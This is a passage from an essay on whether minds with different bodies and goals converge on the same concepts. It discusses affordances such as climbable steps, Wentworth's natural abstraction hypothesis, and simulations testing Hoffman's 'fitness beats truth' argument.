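Half of the steps are 60 centimetres or lower, and the adult can climb all of these, which leaves no uncertainty about them. In the higher half, he can climb only those between 60 and 70.4 centimetres, or 10.4 / 40 = 0.26 of them. This leaves 0.83 bits of uncertainty about a step in the higher half, or 0.41 bits on average over all steps. So the one bit about height supplies 0.95 − 0.41 = 0.54 bits about whether the adult can climb the step. The same calculation for the child gives 0.64 of 0.98 bits.

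| | Adult | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Highest climbable step | 70.4 cm | 52.8 cm |
| Share of all steps climbable | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Uncertainty before learning anything | 0.95 bits | 0.98 bits |
| Share climbable, 60 cm or lower | 1 | 0.82 |
| Uncertainty, 60 cm or lower | 0 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Share climbable, above 60 cm | 0.26 | 0 |
| Uncertainty, above 60 cm | 0.83 bits | 0 bits |
| Average uncertainty left | 0.41 bits | 0.34 bits |
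| Information supplied | 0.54 bits | 0.64 bits |

Moving the dividing line to 70.4 centimetres would let the one-bit summary fully answer the question for the adult, but the observer would then get only 0.39 bits about the child.

Slightly more detail makes a large difference. If the observer learns which of eight ten-centimetre bands the step's height falls in, she has 3 bits about the height. She then has 0.92 of the 0.95 bits about whether the adult can climb the step and 0.87 of the 0.98 bits for the child, although nobody chose the bands for either of them. For any leg length, she lacks at most an eighth of a bit, because a person's limit can fall inside only one of the eight bands. So when an affordance depends on a quantity such as height, a fairly coarse summary is nearly enough for everyone, and most mistakes involve steps close to a person's limit.

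### What light carries

The best evidence that concepts tied to action can be recovered is that people see what they could do with distant objects, using light that has travelled from the objects' surfaces to the eye. For example, someone can see from across the street that she could climb a wall.

The same information also reaches many places at once. Gibson pointed out that invariants in the light let two children see the same solid shape from different positions, and so perceive what a toy affords them both. This resembles the redundancy condition for natural latents, because each child can work out the shape from her own view.

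However, the children share the shape but not everything they can do with it. A child with larger hands may be able to grasp a ball that the other can't. Gibson thought that a child starts by perceiving what things afford her own body and has to learn what they afford other people. He wrote that she begins to be socialised only once she has learned this.

Redundancy doesn't select the facts that matter for action either. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a picture of a bike, where a viewer can work out the bike's colour from any small patch. Colour doesn't affect who can ride the bike, but saddle height does, and a viewer can't work that out from a small patch of the frame.

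In Wentworth's theory, two things are far apart when many noisy steps separate them. A few metres of clear air add very little noise, so the light that reaches someone across the street from a brick wall still carries the texture of the bricks and the cracks in the mortar, which is far more detail than a compact summary would keep. Seeing that one can climb the wall therefore doesn't show that this affordance would survive in a summary of only a few dimensions.

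The limits of eyesight provide a rough test over longer distances. People with normal vision can make out details about one minute of arc across, or a sixtieth of a degree. At 350 metres, this angle spans about 10 centimetres, so a person can judge a step's height to roughly the ten-centimetre bands of the earlier example. At 2.75 kilometres, it spans 80 centimetres, the whole range of step heights in that example. The cracks in the mortar become invisible at a much shorter distance than the height does. Whether someone can climb a step is therefore among the facts that can be recovered after a fair amount of blurring, though not after any amount.

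### Judging what other people can do

If information about someone's body also travels, an observer should be able to work out what that person can do. Stoffregen et al. (1999), in *Perceiving affordances for another person's actions*, asked observers to look at tall and short actors standing next to a chair and judge the highest seat each actor could use and the height each would prefer. The researchers expressed each judgment in three ways: in centimetres, as a proportion of the observer's leg length, and as a proportion of the actor's leg length. On the last measure, the judgments reflected the real order of the actors' abilities.

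Stoffregen et al. also showed observers displays of the actors' movements instead of the live actors. The observers distinguished tall actors from short ones only if a display contained direct information about how the actor related to the chair. This makes sense because a tall person far away can look the same size as a short person nearby. To recover an affordance, an observer needs the body and the environment on a common scale, which separate descriptions of each may not provide.

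Getting the order right is a modest achievement, because people's estimates can still be inaccurate. In *Does lacking information about your affordances impact your perception of others’ affordances?*, Jones, Widlus and Garcia (2020) measured the size of these errors. Each of 34 students told a woman to move towards or away from a hanging cylinder until they judged that she was at the farthest point from which she could reach it. Her actual reach was 96.4 centimetres, and the students misjudged it by 17 per cent on average, or nearly 17 centimetres, even though they stood only about 60 centimetres to one side of the line between her and the cylinder.

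If the students judged her reach by first perceiving their own, holding their arms behind their backs should have made them less accurate, because people use arm movements to perceive how far they can reach. But the average error was 16 per cent with their arms held back and 18 per cent with their arms free. Their answers were also somewhat closer to the woman's reach than to their own. Jones and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, but these results count against the idea that observers always start from their own bodies.

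People can also judge actions that unfold quickly. In *Perceiving the affordance of interceptability for another*, observers called out when they thought an actor could no longer intercept a ball on a screen. Their calls were similar in number and timing to the actor's own, and hiding part of the screen made no significant difference.

Ji and Pan (2019), in *Can I Choose a Throwable Object for You?*, tested how much an observer has to know about the other person. They recruited ten people who could throw a tennis ball at least 30 metres and selected four who differed in sex and apparent fitness. Twenty other experienced throwers met these four and ranked balls by how far each of the four could throw them. The rankings agreed well with the actual throwing distances. In a second experiment, participants who saw only photographs of the throwers standing still did as well as those who saw videos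 of them throwing.

These results suggest that a photograph contains enough information about a person's build for this task, but the task may not require much. If the best ball for a strong thrower is usually also the best for a weak one, participants could do well by choosing the balls they would throw themselves. A better test would use pairs of balls that different throwers should rank in opposite orders.

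### When appearances mislead

Gibson accepted that light can mislead people, and he called the patterns responsible "misinformation". In one of his examples, a man walks into a closed glass door. The edges of the doorway are visible, and as he approaches, the opening appears to widen evenly, just as an open doorway would. A little dirt or a reflection would have let him see the glass. Quicksand can look like firm sand, a covered pit like solid ground, poison ivy like ordinary ivy and acid like water. In each case, two environments look the same but offer the same body different things, so the condition for recovery fails if light is the only source of information.

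Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk's visual cliff, a sheet of glass over a drop, is an experimental version of this kind of case. Normally, an animal has no support where a surface drops away. The glass gave the infants' hands a firm surface, but the light still had the pattern that comes from an edge with a drop beyond it.

James Gibson concluded that the infants who refused to crawl onto the glass had misperceived the support. The refusal alone doesn't prove this, because an infant who felt that the glass was firm might still not have trusted it over a drop. Either way, an infant couldn't tell from the pattern of depth in the light that the glass would support their weight.

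Gibson expected sceptics to object that light carries information about colour and texture but not about whether something is good to eat. He replied that a combination of invariants is itself an invariant, so the visual system might detect a very complex pattern that specifies food. The colour of a berry, for example, indicates whether it is ripe. This is a good answer when food and poison reflect light in subtly different ways. But by the data processing inequality, combining features can't supply information that the features jointly lack. If two plants reflect exactly the same light, no pattern in the light, however complex, can distinguish them.

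Such failures may be rare enough that an affordance is still nearly recoverable. If one in a hundred openings that look clear contains a clean sheet of glass, the uncertainty about each opening is only about 0.08 bits. But this figure doesn't account for how badly a person could be hurt by walking into the glass.

Information about the missing facts may also travel by means other than light. The glass door will keep out the draught tomorrow, and a heavy stone left on the quicksand will sink. Poison ivy passes its chemistry on to its seedlings. These facts help predict events far away in time, so a summary made for prediction could include them even though a passer-by can't see them. The visual cliff and the glass door are therefore good evidence that vision has limits, but weaker evidence that action requires facts with no influence at a distance.

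Hiding places are a more unusual case because their value depends on light not reaching other people. Gibson defined a good hiding place as one that is concealed from nearly every point of observation. A child across the garden can still recognise one because she can see the opaque wall that would hide her, but she can't see whether there is room behind it or whether another child is already there.

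### Facts that matter on contact

To stand on a slope without slipping, a person needs enough friction between shoe and ground. If the slope has angle θ, the coefficient of friction μ must satisfy

μ ≥ tan θ,

which means at least 0.18 on a slope of 10°. A walker may see the angle from across a valley, but the friction depends on the shoe and the ground together. The appearance of the ground gives only a hint, since polished dry tiles can shine as brightly as wet ones. Often the walker has to put a foot down to find out.

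Weight can be just as hard to see. Ji and Pan covered their balls in identical white tape. Balls 12 centimetres wide weighed between 108 and 402 grams, and participants had to heft the balls before ranking them. They needed to know the weight as well as the size, because a larger ball had to be heavier to seem as throwable as a smaller one.

An object's weight can last much longer than the friction of a surface. A ball filled with lead will still be heavy next year, and its weight will affect whether it floats, how far it rolls and how much it costs to post. A summary used to predict distant events would probably include that weight. But the friction of an icy path may change before noon. How slippery one patch is at breakfast can determine whether somebody falls, yet there may be no trace of it by the following week.

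Other cues fade over distance. The tick's cues include a mammal's smell, warmth and hair. In still air, the concentration of a smell from a steady source is inversely proportional to distance, so it is a tenth as strong at 5 metres as at half a metre. The electric field that leads a shark to a buried flatfish shrinks roughly with the cube of the distance, so it is about a thousandth as strong ten times as far away. The information disappears when wind and other sources of smell, or other electric fields, vary more than the signal does. As with the heat from the toaster, predictable weakening alone doesn't destroy it.

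In these cases, we need to distinguish a kind of thing from a particular opportunity. Deer have warm, hairy bodies all their lives, and so do their offspring. A mind that knows this and how ticks feed can include deer among the things a tick can bite. Whether a deer will brush against a certain twig this morning depends on its path to within a few centimetres. A distant observer may know how many deer live in the wood but not the path each one will take. She can therefore recover the tick's category, and often its chances of a meal, but not when it will get one. Since a concept groups things of a kind, losing the exact moment harms concepts less than it harms the timing of actions.

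Whether a key opens a particular lock depends on the details of its shape. If a key has five cuts, each with one of six possible depths, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible patterns, so identifying one takes about 12.9 bits. Somebody across a room can see that the object belongs to the category *key* and probably opens a lock, but not whether it belongs to the narrower category *things that open this door*, meaning the door beside her. A rough description of the teeth wouldn't be enough, because a cut of slightly the wrong depth may make the key useless. With steps, by contrast, a small error about the height matters only near a person's limit.

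The pattern of a key isn't completely local, though, because a matching pattern exists in the lock, which may be in another city. If X₁ is the key and X₂ is the lock, the pattern may be close to a natural latent, since one can work it out from either object and it explains most of what they share. Almost nothing else in the world is connected with the pattern, so whether the key's teeth carry information at a distance depends on which distant object one considers.

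### Facts about the body

So far, the observer has known the body exactly. In the steps example, suppose she knows the height of a step but not who wants to climb it, and the adult and the child are equally likely. Both can climb any step below 52.8 centimetres, and neither can climb one above 70.4. For the 22 per cent of steps in between, whether a step can be climbed depends on who is there. She therefore has one bit of uncertainty about each of those steps, or 0.22 bits on average over all steps. She cannot remove this uncertainty by learning more about the environment.

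People don't automatically know their own bodies well enough either. *Relating spatial perspective taking to the perception of other's affordances* (Creem-Regehr, Gagnon and colleagues, 2013) reviews a study of people using a wheelchair for the first time. They often thought they could get through openings only 0.92 times as wide as the chair. After eight days of practice they had improved, but they were still less accurate than when judging openings without the chair.

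Experiments with blocks under people's feet show how they learn about such changes. According to Creem-Regehr and colleagues, participants learned to judge seats correctly over about 30 attempts without ever sitting down, but they needed to move. Those who looked through a peephole, or had to keep their heads against a wall, adjusted much less. So a person learns some of the facts in B by moving, and a mind given only a description of the room would lack them.

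An observer may find another person's strength harder to judge than their size, and may lack the experience to judge it even when they can see the person clearly. Creem-Regehr and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated how high someone could reach by jumping. Watching that person lift something improved the estimates, but watching them twist from side to side didn't. Basketball players were better than novices at estimating another person's jump, but no better at estimating the highest seat that person could use.

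When observers lack such information, they may rely on their own bodies. In another experiment that Creem-Regehr and colleagues review, observers walked around wearing ankle weights and then gave lower estimates of how high an unweighted person could jump. But Fine, Kloos and Jenkins (2013), in *How high can you jump?*, found a different result with weighted backpacks. After walking ten laps with the backpack on, adults lowered their estimates of their own jumping reach from 222 to 210 centimetres, but their estimates for an actor fell only from 219 to 216. Children aged four and five lowered their estimates for themselves from 179 to 157, while their estimates for the actor rose slightly.

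The participants had never seen the actor walk, jump or reach. Before putting on the backpacks, adults underestimated the actor's jumping reach by an average of 16 centimetres, and children by 45. The difference in eye height between participant and actor accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in these errors. Fine and colleagues had predicted that eye height would matter. But they analysed children and adults together, so the result may partly reflect other differences between the age groups, such as how well each understood what an adult can do.

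People show a similar bias even when they judge someone's height, which is in plain view. In *Judgments of others’ heights are biased toward the height of the perceiver*, Twedt, Crawford and Proffitt (2015) asked participants to judge the heights of people walking past. The errors grew as the difference between the participant's height and the other person's increased. So an observer may make mistakes even when the light contains the information she needs. This doesn't violate the condition for recovery, which concerns what someone could work out from S and B, but it does make people's mistakes poor evidence that the information was missing.

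### Two replies

A defender of the prediction-based account can reply that "far" has no fixed scale. Wentworth and Lorell allow any two parts of the world to serve as X₁ and X₂, so we could choose a patch of ice and a walker's balance half a second later, and friction would then be relevant at a distance. Their die example shows how much the choice can matter, since one roll reveals very little about the die's bias, while two batches of 500 rolls each give nearly the same estimate of it. But the reply doesn't settle who should choose the parts. If we choose the ice and the walker because walking matters to us, the concept still depends on action. If we allow every possible choice, the summaries may together be as large as the world.

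Another reply is that agents' actions carry local facts outward. People who cross a bog tread a path where the ground is firm, and an observer on a hilltop can see from the path where the ground will hold a person. But ground that nobody has walked on has no path, and a path made by people may not show where a horse would sink. The reply therefore doesn't explain how to recover affordances that nobody has used, and the information that reaches the hilltop depends partly on the bodies of those who crossed the bog.

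## Would agents with different bodies and goals settle on the same concepts?

If a person and a horse both know how firm the ground is in each part of a bog, either could in principle work out where the other can walk. But they may never learn the same facts, because their senses and needs differ. Wentworth's convergence claim is that a wide variety of minds learn approximately the same summaries despite such differences.

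### Pressure and the single particle

In 2024 Martín Soto published a conversation in which he questioned this claim. He argued that people find pressure a useful concept for a gas because they care about things on their own scale. Someone who cared only about the position of one particle would have no use for it.

Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature would still be a summary statistic for that person's question. They contain nearly everything she can learn from observing the gas now about its state much later, and that later state includes the particle's position. Soto objected that the pressure carries no information about where the particle is.

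Both of them were right. Because the molecules collide chaotically, she can learn from an ordinary observation only that the particle will be somewhere in the container an hour from now. Pressure, volume and temperature meet the definition of a summary statistic, because she can predict the particle's position as well from them as from the whole observation. But she can predict it equally well from the shape of the container, so she has no reason to keep track of the pressure. Wentworth allowed for a similar case, in which she cares about an extremely fine detail of the position. No observation helps her predict that detail, so an empty summary is sufficient.

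Wentworth also argued that observers can't freely choose which features of a gas to track. Their senses limit what they can distinguish, and they can only choose how much of that to discard. Predicting the particle would take extraordinarily precise measurements, so caring about it doesn't give anyone a new concept to use. Soto concluded that the summary must depend on the observer's senses, since an observer with different senses starts from different distinctions. He added that it may depend on goals too, if a summary only has to answer the question the observer cares about. Wentworth agreed.

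They also agreed on why these differences might shrink. People can't see infrared light, but they can build cameras that detect it. Soto suggested that any agents able to extend their senses this way could eventually observe similar sets of facts, and would therefore form similar concepts. He found this plausible but wanted a quantitative argument, because how much agents converge is an empirical question.

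### The pixel game

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the same dispute, argues that two minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are alike. It considers one kind of likeness at a time. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept *blue*, and a person who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one. A program with unlimited memory can store a separate rule for every situation, so it needs no groupings. To isolate the effect of goals, the essay describes a game for two agents that differ only in their goals.

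The board has 6 × 6 pixels, each of which starts out black or white at random. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps it gets a score:

- Agent A gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half.
- Agent B gets a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the 4 × 4 square inside it.

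Both agents have to fit their strategy into a short program, so neither can store a rule for each pixel. The essay predicts that A will group the pixels into top and bottom halves, and B into a rim and a centre. This is a thought experiment, but the prediction is plausible because these groupings keep the programs short.

The two groupings are independent. The top and bottom halves each have 18 pixels, eight of which belong to the central square, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives zero bits of information about whether it is on the rim.

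However, a random board is a poor test of a hypothesis about structure in the environment, because the board has so little structure. No pixel's colour helps predict any other's, so there is no compact summary for the agents to discover. The board does have a layout, and to move the cursor, both agents need to know which squares are next to each other.

Once the agents start to play, their goals also create structure, as one reader of the essay pointed out. Suppose a newcomer sees the board after a perfect game but doesn't know which agent played. If the top-left pixel is black, it was A, and if it is white, it was B. Either way, she can now predict the other 35 pixels. She could have identified the agent from any one of half the pixels on the board. This gives her a reason to learn both groupings, whatever her own goal is.

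In the essay's comments, Wentworth accepted that convergence requires similar environments but denied that it requires similar goals. He said it would count against his hypothesis if capable agents with different goals used different concepts in the same environment, provided the goals rewarded fairly general abilities and the agents acquired them. On his view, a generally capable agent needs to be able to use almost all the natural abstractions in its environment, while a narrower agent uses only some.

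He gave a similar answer about the senses. The more two agents' senses differ, the more ability he expects them to need before their concepts converge. Another reader cited deaf-blind people, who can acquire ordinary concepts through touch. Some of them follow speech by feeling the speaker's face. This is good evidence that different senses can lead to the same concepts, although deaf-blind people learn many of these concepts from people who already have them.

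Wentworth claims that reasoning can be correct and take little computation only if it uses natural abstractions. He allows that a mind could reason without them. For example, it could try to predict a gas by simulating it at the quantum level, but this would take an exponentially large amount of computation. The pixel game shows why this argument depends on agents having broad goals. The concept "top half" takes little computation to use and gives A a perfect score, although nothing about the board before the game makes the top half special.

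The condition about general ability could make the hypothesis impossible to refute. If two capable agents used different concepts, a defender could say that one of them wasn't general enough. To prevent this, researchers would have to measure generality without looking at the concepts, for instance by the range and depth of the goals an agent can achieve, as Richens and colleagues do in their theorem.

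### Goals that come late

Soto asked Wentworth why he wasn't worried about concepts that depend on goals. Wentworth answered that some agents don't learn their goals until late. He compared them to board game players who find out how to win only near the end. Until then, they can collect resources, gather information and build general-purpose tools, because these will probably help whatever the winning condition turns out to be. Such players have a reason to learn concepts that serve many goals, and to become good at picking up new concepts.

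In the pixel game, an agent that finds out halfway through whether it has A's goal or B's should track both which half each pixel is in and whether the pixel is on the rim. This makes four groups instead of two. But if the goal could be any pattern of black and white, there are 2³⁶ possible goals, or about 69 billion, and the agent has to treat every pixel separately. Uncertainty about goals gives agents a reason to keep more distinctions, but it doesn't explain why their summaries should be compact. Compactness has to come from the environment, as when chaos erases detail so that no agent can use it.

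One of Soto's readers objected that a limited agent can't learn everything that might be useful. Convergence looks easy in the gas example because a gas has only one useful level of description above the molecules. A forest has many, from cells and leaves to trees and hillsides, and a limited agent will learn the few that serve its actual goals. Wentworth answers that a generally intelligent agent can learn the others when it needs them. This is a weaker kind of agreement, because a botanist and a logger who could learn each other's concepts may still see different things in the same forest.

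### Concepts as groups of similar rewards

In a 2021 comment on Wentworth's plan to test the hypothesis, Kaj Sotala proposed that concepts depend on goals from the start. Evolution favours animals that find it rewarding to do what helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, so Sotala expected animals to group situations that are similar with regard to reward. If a single action leads to a rewarded situation from any of four others, an animal should develop one concept for all four. This concept should be closer to its concept of the rewarded situation than to its concept of a situation many steps away. Similarly, a small child finds the difference between children and adults natural because adults can do so much more to help or hinder her.

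Sotala's main example was traditional Polynesian navigation. A navigator sailing between two islands imagines a third and keeps track of its position relative to the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this third island for a refuge in case of trouble, but sometimes it doesn't exist. The navigators, in turn, had great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above.

A simple calculation shows what the third island is for. Suppose that the voyage is 100 kilometres long and that the reference island lies 50 kilometres to one side of the halfway point. If φ is the angle between the canoe's course and the direction of the island, the distance covered in kilometres is

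x = 50 − 50 / tan φ.

The angle is 45° at the start, 90° halfway and 135° on arrival. The navigator can work out the distance from the angle, and somebody with a map can do the reverse. An imaginary island works just as well, because the angle is only used to measure progress.

The two methods therefore track the same information in different forms. This is compatible with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which guarantees only that each of two minds can compute the other's variable. But the anthropologists' difficulties show that this guarantee may help little in practice, since two people can have mathematically equivalent concepts and still fail to understand each other for a long time.

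Wentworth replied to Sotala that values help determine which concepts an agent uses, but not which concepts are available. An alien who watched the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would have no concept of a tree, just like an alien who had never seen the Earth. But Wentworth believes that the available concepts are approximately *discrete*, with gaps between them. An agent may have the concept *tree* or lack it, but no natural concept is only slightly different from *tree*.

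Another reader objected that small changes in an agent's values, training or senses ought to produce small changes in its concepts. Wentworth answered with a picture of points scattered in six clusters. One method of sorting the points might find all six, while a cruder one might merge them into three groups or two. Different methods will also put the edges of a cluster in slightly different places. But no continuous series of groupings runs from six clusters to one.

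Sotala had also mentioned that American law once gave landowners everything above their land, however high, and that legislators narrowed this right once aircraft existed. He took this as a sign that people reshape a concept when it gets in the way of something they value. Wentworth thought only the definition had changed, because legal definitions are imperfect attempts to capture concepts people already have. Wentworth may be right about this case, but if every change in how people use a word can count as a better definition of an old concept, no such change could be evidence against discreteness.

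### A test on stairs

Stairs provide a clearer test. By Warren's ratio, the highest step a person can climb is 0.88 times their leg length, which is 70.4 centimetres for legs of 80 centimetres and 71.3 for legs of 81. "Steps I can climb" is thus a different category for each leg length, and because leg length varies continuously, these categories can be arbitrarily close together. If they are natural abstractions, then natural abstractions aren't discrete.

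Wentworth could reply that the natural concept is a different one. A reader of *Abstractions are not Natural* likewise argued that because cultures have measured in metres, yards and cubits, the metre isn't a natural abstraction, but distance and relative distance are. For stairs, this suggests two candidates, the height of the step and the ratio of that height to the climber's leg length.

Height is the better concept for describing the step. A 60-centimetre step is the same height for everyone, and it will probably still be that height in twenty years. The ratio of its height to a child's leg length falls from 1 to 0.75 as the child's legs grow from 60 to 80 centimetres. Someone who knows only the ratio can't predict anything about the step without also knowing whose legs were measured and when.

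The ratio is the better concept for describing what people can do because the same rule then applies to short and tall people. The rule is a single concept that includes the person as a variable, much like the relation between actor, object and environment in the logic of affordances. Applying the rule to different people produces the continuum of categories.

This reply preserves the claim that concepts are discrete but weakens it, because adding a variable can turn any continuum of categories into a single concept. Minds plausibly still share variables such as height, but the categories into which walkers sort the rocks on a hillside vary continuously with their leg length.

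In some environments, agents with different bodies form the same categories. Suppose that every step in a town is lower than 20 centimetres and every wall is higher than a metre. An adult and a child whose climbing limits differ by nearly 20 centimetres will still agree about which steps and walls they can climb, as long as both limits fall within that gap. The same is true of other climbers with different limits if their environment has a gap like those between Wentworth's clusters. The gap in the town is not independent of people's bodies, though, because builders make steps to suit human legs.

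### Does fitness beat truth?

The reply about height depends on people perceiving the real heights of things. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution gives us no reason to expect this. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where icons and folders help the user without resembling what is on the disk. On his view, even space and time may be part of the desktop rather than the world. If he is right, species with different needs could have different desktops, and they would share no accurate picture of the world.

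A frog whose eggs hatched only in moderately salty water would not need to distinguish very salty pools from very fresh ones when choosing where to lay them. It would do best with one percept that meant "bad" for both and another that meant "good" for the pools in between. In Hoffman's simulations, agents that perceived payoffs in this way drove out agents that perceived the real amounts.

Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and colleagues also proved a theorem, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), that compares two strategies. An agent with the "truth" strategy estimates the most probable state of the world and acts on that estimate. An agent with the "fitness" strategy chooses the option with the highest expected payoff,

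Σ p(w | x) f(w),

where x is the sensory signal, the sum runs over the possible states w, and f(w) is the payoff in each state.

Suppose the frog has to choose between a clear pool and a cloudy one, each with one of three possible salt levels, which have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In the clear pool, 10 eggs would hatch at the most probable level and none at the others. In the cloudy pool, 5 would hatch at the most probable level and 8 at either of the others. A frog with the truth strategy compares 10 with 5 and picks the clear pool, where it can expect 4 eggs to hatch. A frog with the fitness strategy picks the cloudy pool, where it can expect 6.8.

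The truth strategy fails here because it throws away the frog's uncertainty. A third frog that estimated the probability of every salt level as accurately as possible, then calculated the expected payoffs, would do exactly as well as the frog with the fitness strategy. The theorem therefore doesn't show that accurate beliefs are a disadvantage. Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, carried a related objection to the simulations, which is that the winning agents also represent something accurately. They accurately represent payoffs, and they beat agents that accurately represent something the game separates from payoffs.

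Other critics questioned the simplicity of Hoffman's models. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception* argues that they don't account for changes in the environment. The philosopher Manolo Martínez published counterexamples in 2019. According to *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026), these involve information that is useful only when an agent combines several signals. The height of a ledge and the size of the person beside it can be information of this kind. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) concludes that "fitness needs truth" in vision, because seeing where things are requires an accurate internal model.

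### What happens when an agent has many goals?

Hoffman's simulated agents had a single goal. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) repeats his kind of simulation with several goals. In its example, the frog also has to eat, and the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. A frog that perceives very fresh and very salty pools as equally "bad" can't find the larvae.

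Their simulated world contained 11 possible amounts of a resource. Each agent saw every amount as either red or green, and this mapping stayed the same whatever the agent's goal was. In each of 100 rounds, the agents learned which payoff function applied, worked out which colour had the higher average payoff, and picked an item of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their parent's mapping with occasional mutations.

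Berke and colleagues call a set of colours *veridical* if it preserves the order of the amounts, so that all the smaller amounts have one colour and all the larger amounts have the other. Having red at both ends and green in the middle isn't veridical, but it suits a goal like laying eggs. With one payoff function, veridical colours were the most common type at the end of 8 per cent of the simulations. This rose to 12 per cent with 5 functions, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000.

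The variety of the payoff functions mattered more than their number. With only two functions that hardly overlapped, veridical colours won in every simulation. They won in 91 per cent of simulations when the functions overlapped by about half. When the functions were almost identical, Hoffman's result returned, and veridical colours won in only 10 per cent.

The simulated populations also converged. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82 per cent of the agents across 1,000 separate simulations divided the 11 amounts into a group of five and a group of six, with the order preserved. The populations evolved separately, but their payoff functions came from the same distribution in every simulation, so their goals were alike overall. A stronger test would draw the goals of two populations from different distributions.

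Berke and colleagues conclude that people probably perceive the world as it is, but that conclusion goes well beyond these results. An agent with two colours, for example, can't tell an amount of 1 from an amount of 5. Their argument also requires that perception stays the same when goals change. If an apple looked different to a person who wanted to throw it and a person who wanted to eat it, each goal could have its own desktop. Many psychologists deny that goals change perception, but others disagree. Berke and colleagues say their conclusion depends on this point. They also accept that a species with few goals, such as a dung beetle, might fit Hoffman's theory.

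### Which distinctions survive?

A small exact model by Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues shows that an agent can keep more information and still be less accurate. The world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the agent has to name the first digit. If it groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11, it keeps one bit and is always right. If it groups 00 with 10 and keeps the other two states separate, it keeps 1.5 bits on average but is right only three-quarters of the time.

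Splitting a group further never lowers the best possible score, because the agent can ignore the new distinction. So without a penalty for perception, an agent that perceives all four states does as well as one with the right two groups. If each bit perceived carries any penalty, the two groups are better for an agent that only ever needs the first digit. But an agent that may have to name either digit without error must distinguish all four states, so two goals are enough to require a complete picture of this world. The model comes from a preprint and is deliberately tiny, but readers can check every case in it.

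Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint from March 2026, gives a general theory of agents that use one fixed set of percepts for all their tasks. He measures how much two states of the world, w₁ and w₂, differ for an agent by

σ²(w₁, w₂) = average of [f(w₁) − f(w₂)]²,

where the average runs over the agent's tasks f, weighted by how often they occur and how much they matter. If the frog only lays eggs, very fresh and very salty water both have a value of 0, so σ² is 0 and the frog can treat them as one. Now suppose that it looks for larvae equally often, and that fresh water is worth 10 for this and salty water nothing. Then σ² is (0 + 100) / 2 = 50, and a frog that merges the two makes avoidable mistakes.

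Dalla Riva proves that an agent can avoid all such mistakes if and only if it merges no states that its tasks require it to distinguish. Adding a task never reduces the number of distinctions the agent needs. With a single task like laying eggs, a frog with accurate percepts does no worse than one that perceives only payoffs, if it has room for the extra percepts. Hoffman's result is then a case where selection doesn't reward accuracy. Accuracy can become a disadvantage if room is limited or the extra percepts use more resources.

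He also found that having many tasks doesn't ensure that agents evolve percepts that distinguish all the states of the world. He simulated populations with 11 states, 11 available percepts and 50 tasks in each generation. When the tasks distinguished every pair of states strongly, about 65 per cent of the agents evolved percepts that kept all 11 states apart. When some pairs differed only slightly, the figure was about 15 per cent or close to zero, because the advantage of telling those pairs apart was too small to outweigh mutation.

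Two species with enough capacity will both keep any distinction that substantially affects the tasks of both. But keeping the same distinctions doesn't mean they share compact summaries, since agents with enough varied tasks may agree only because they keep everything. When capacity is limited, each species should use it for the tasks that matter most to its survival. In Dalla Riva's example, a bird of prey should distinguish finely between movements but only coarsely between the textures of still objects. He presents the theory as a mathematical version of part of what Uexküll meant by an Umwelt.
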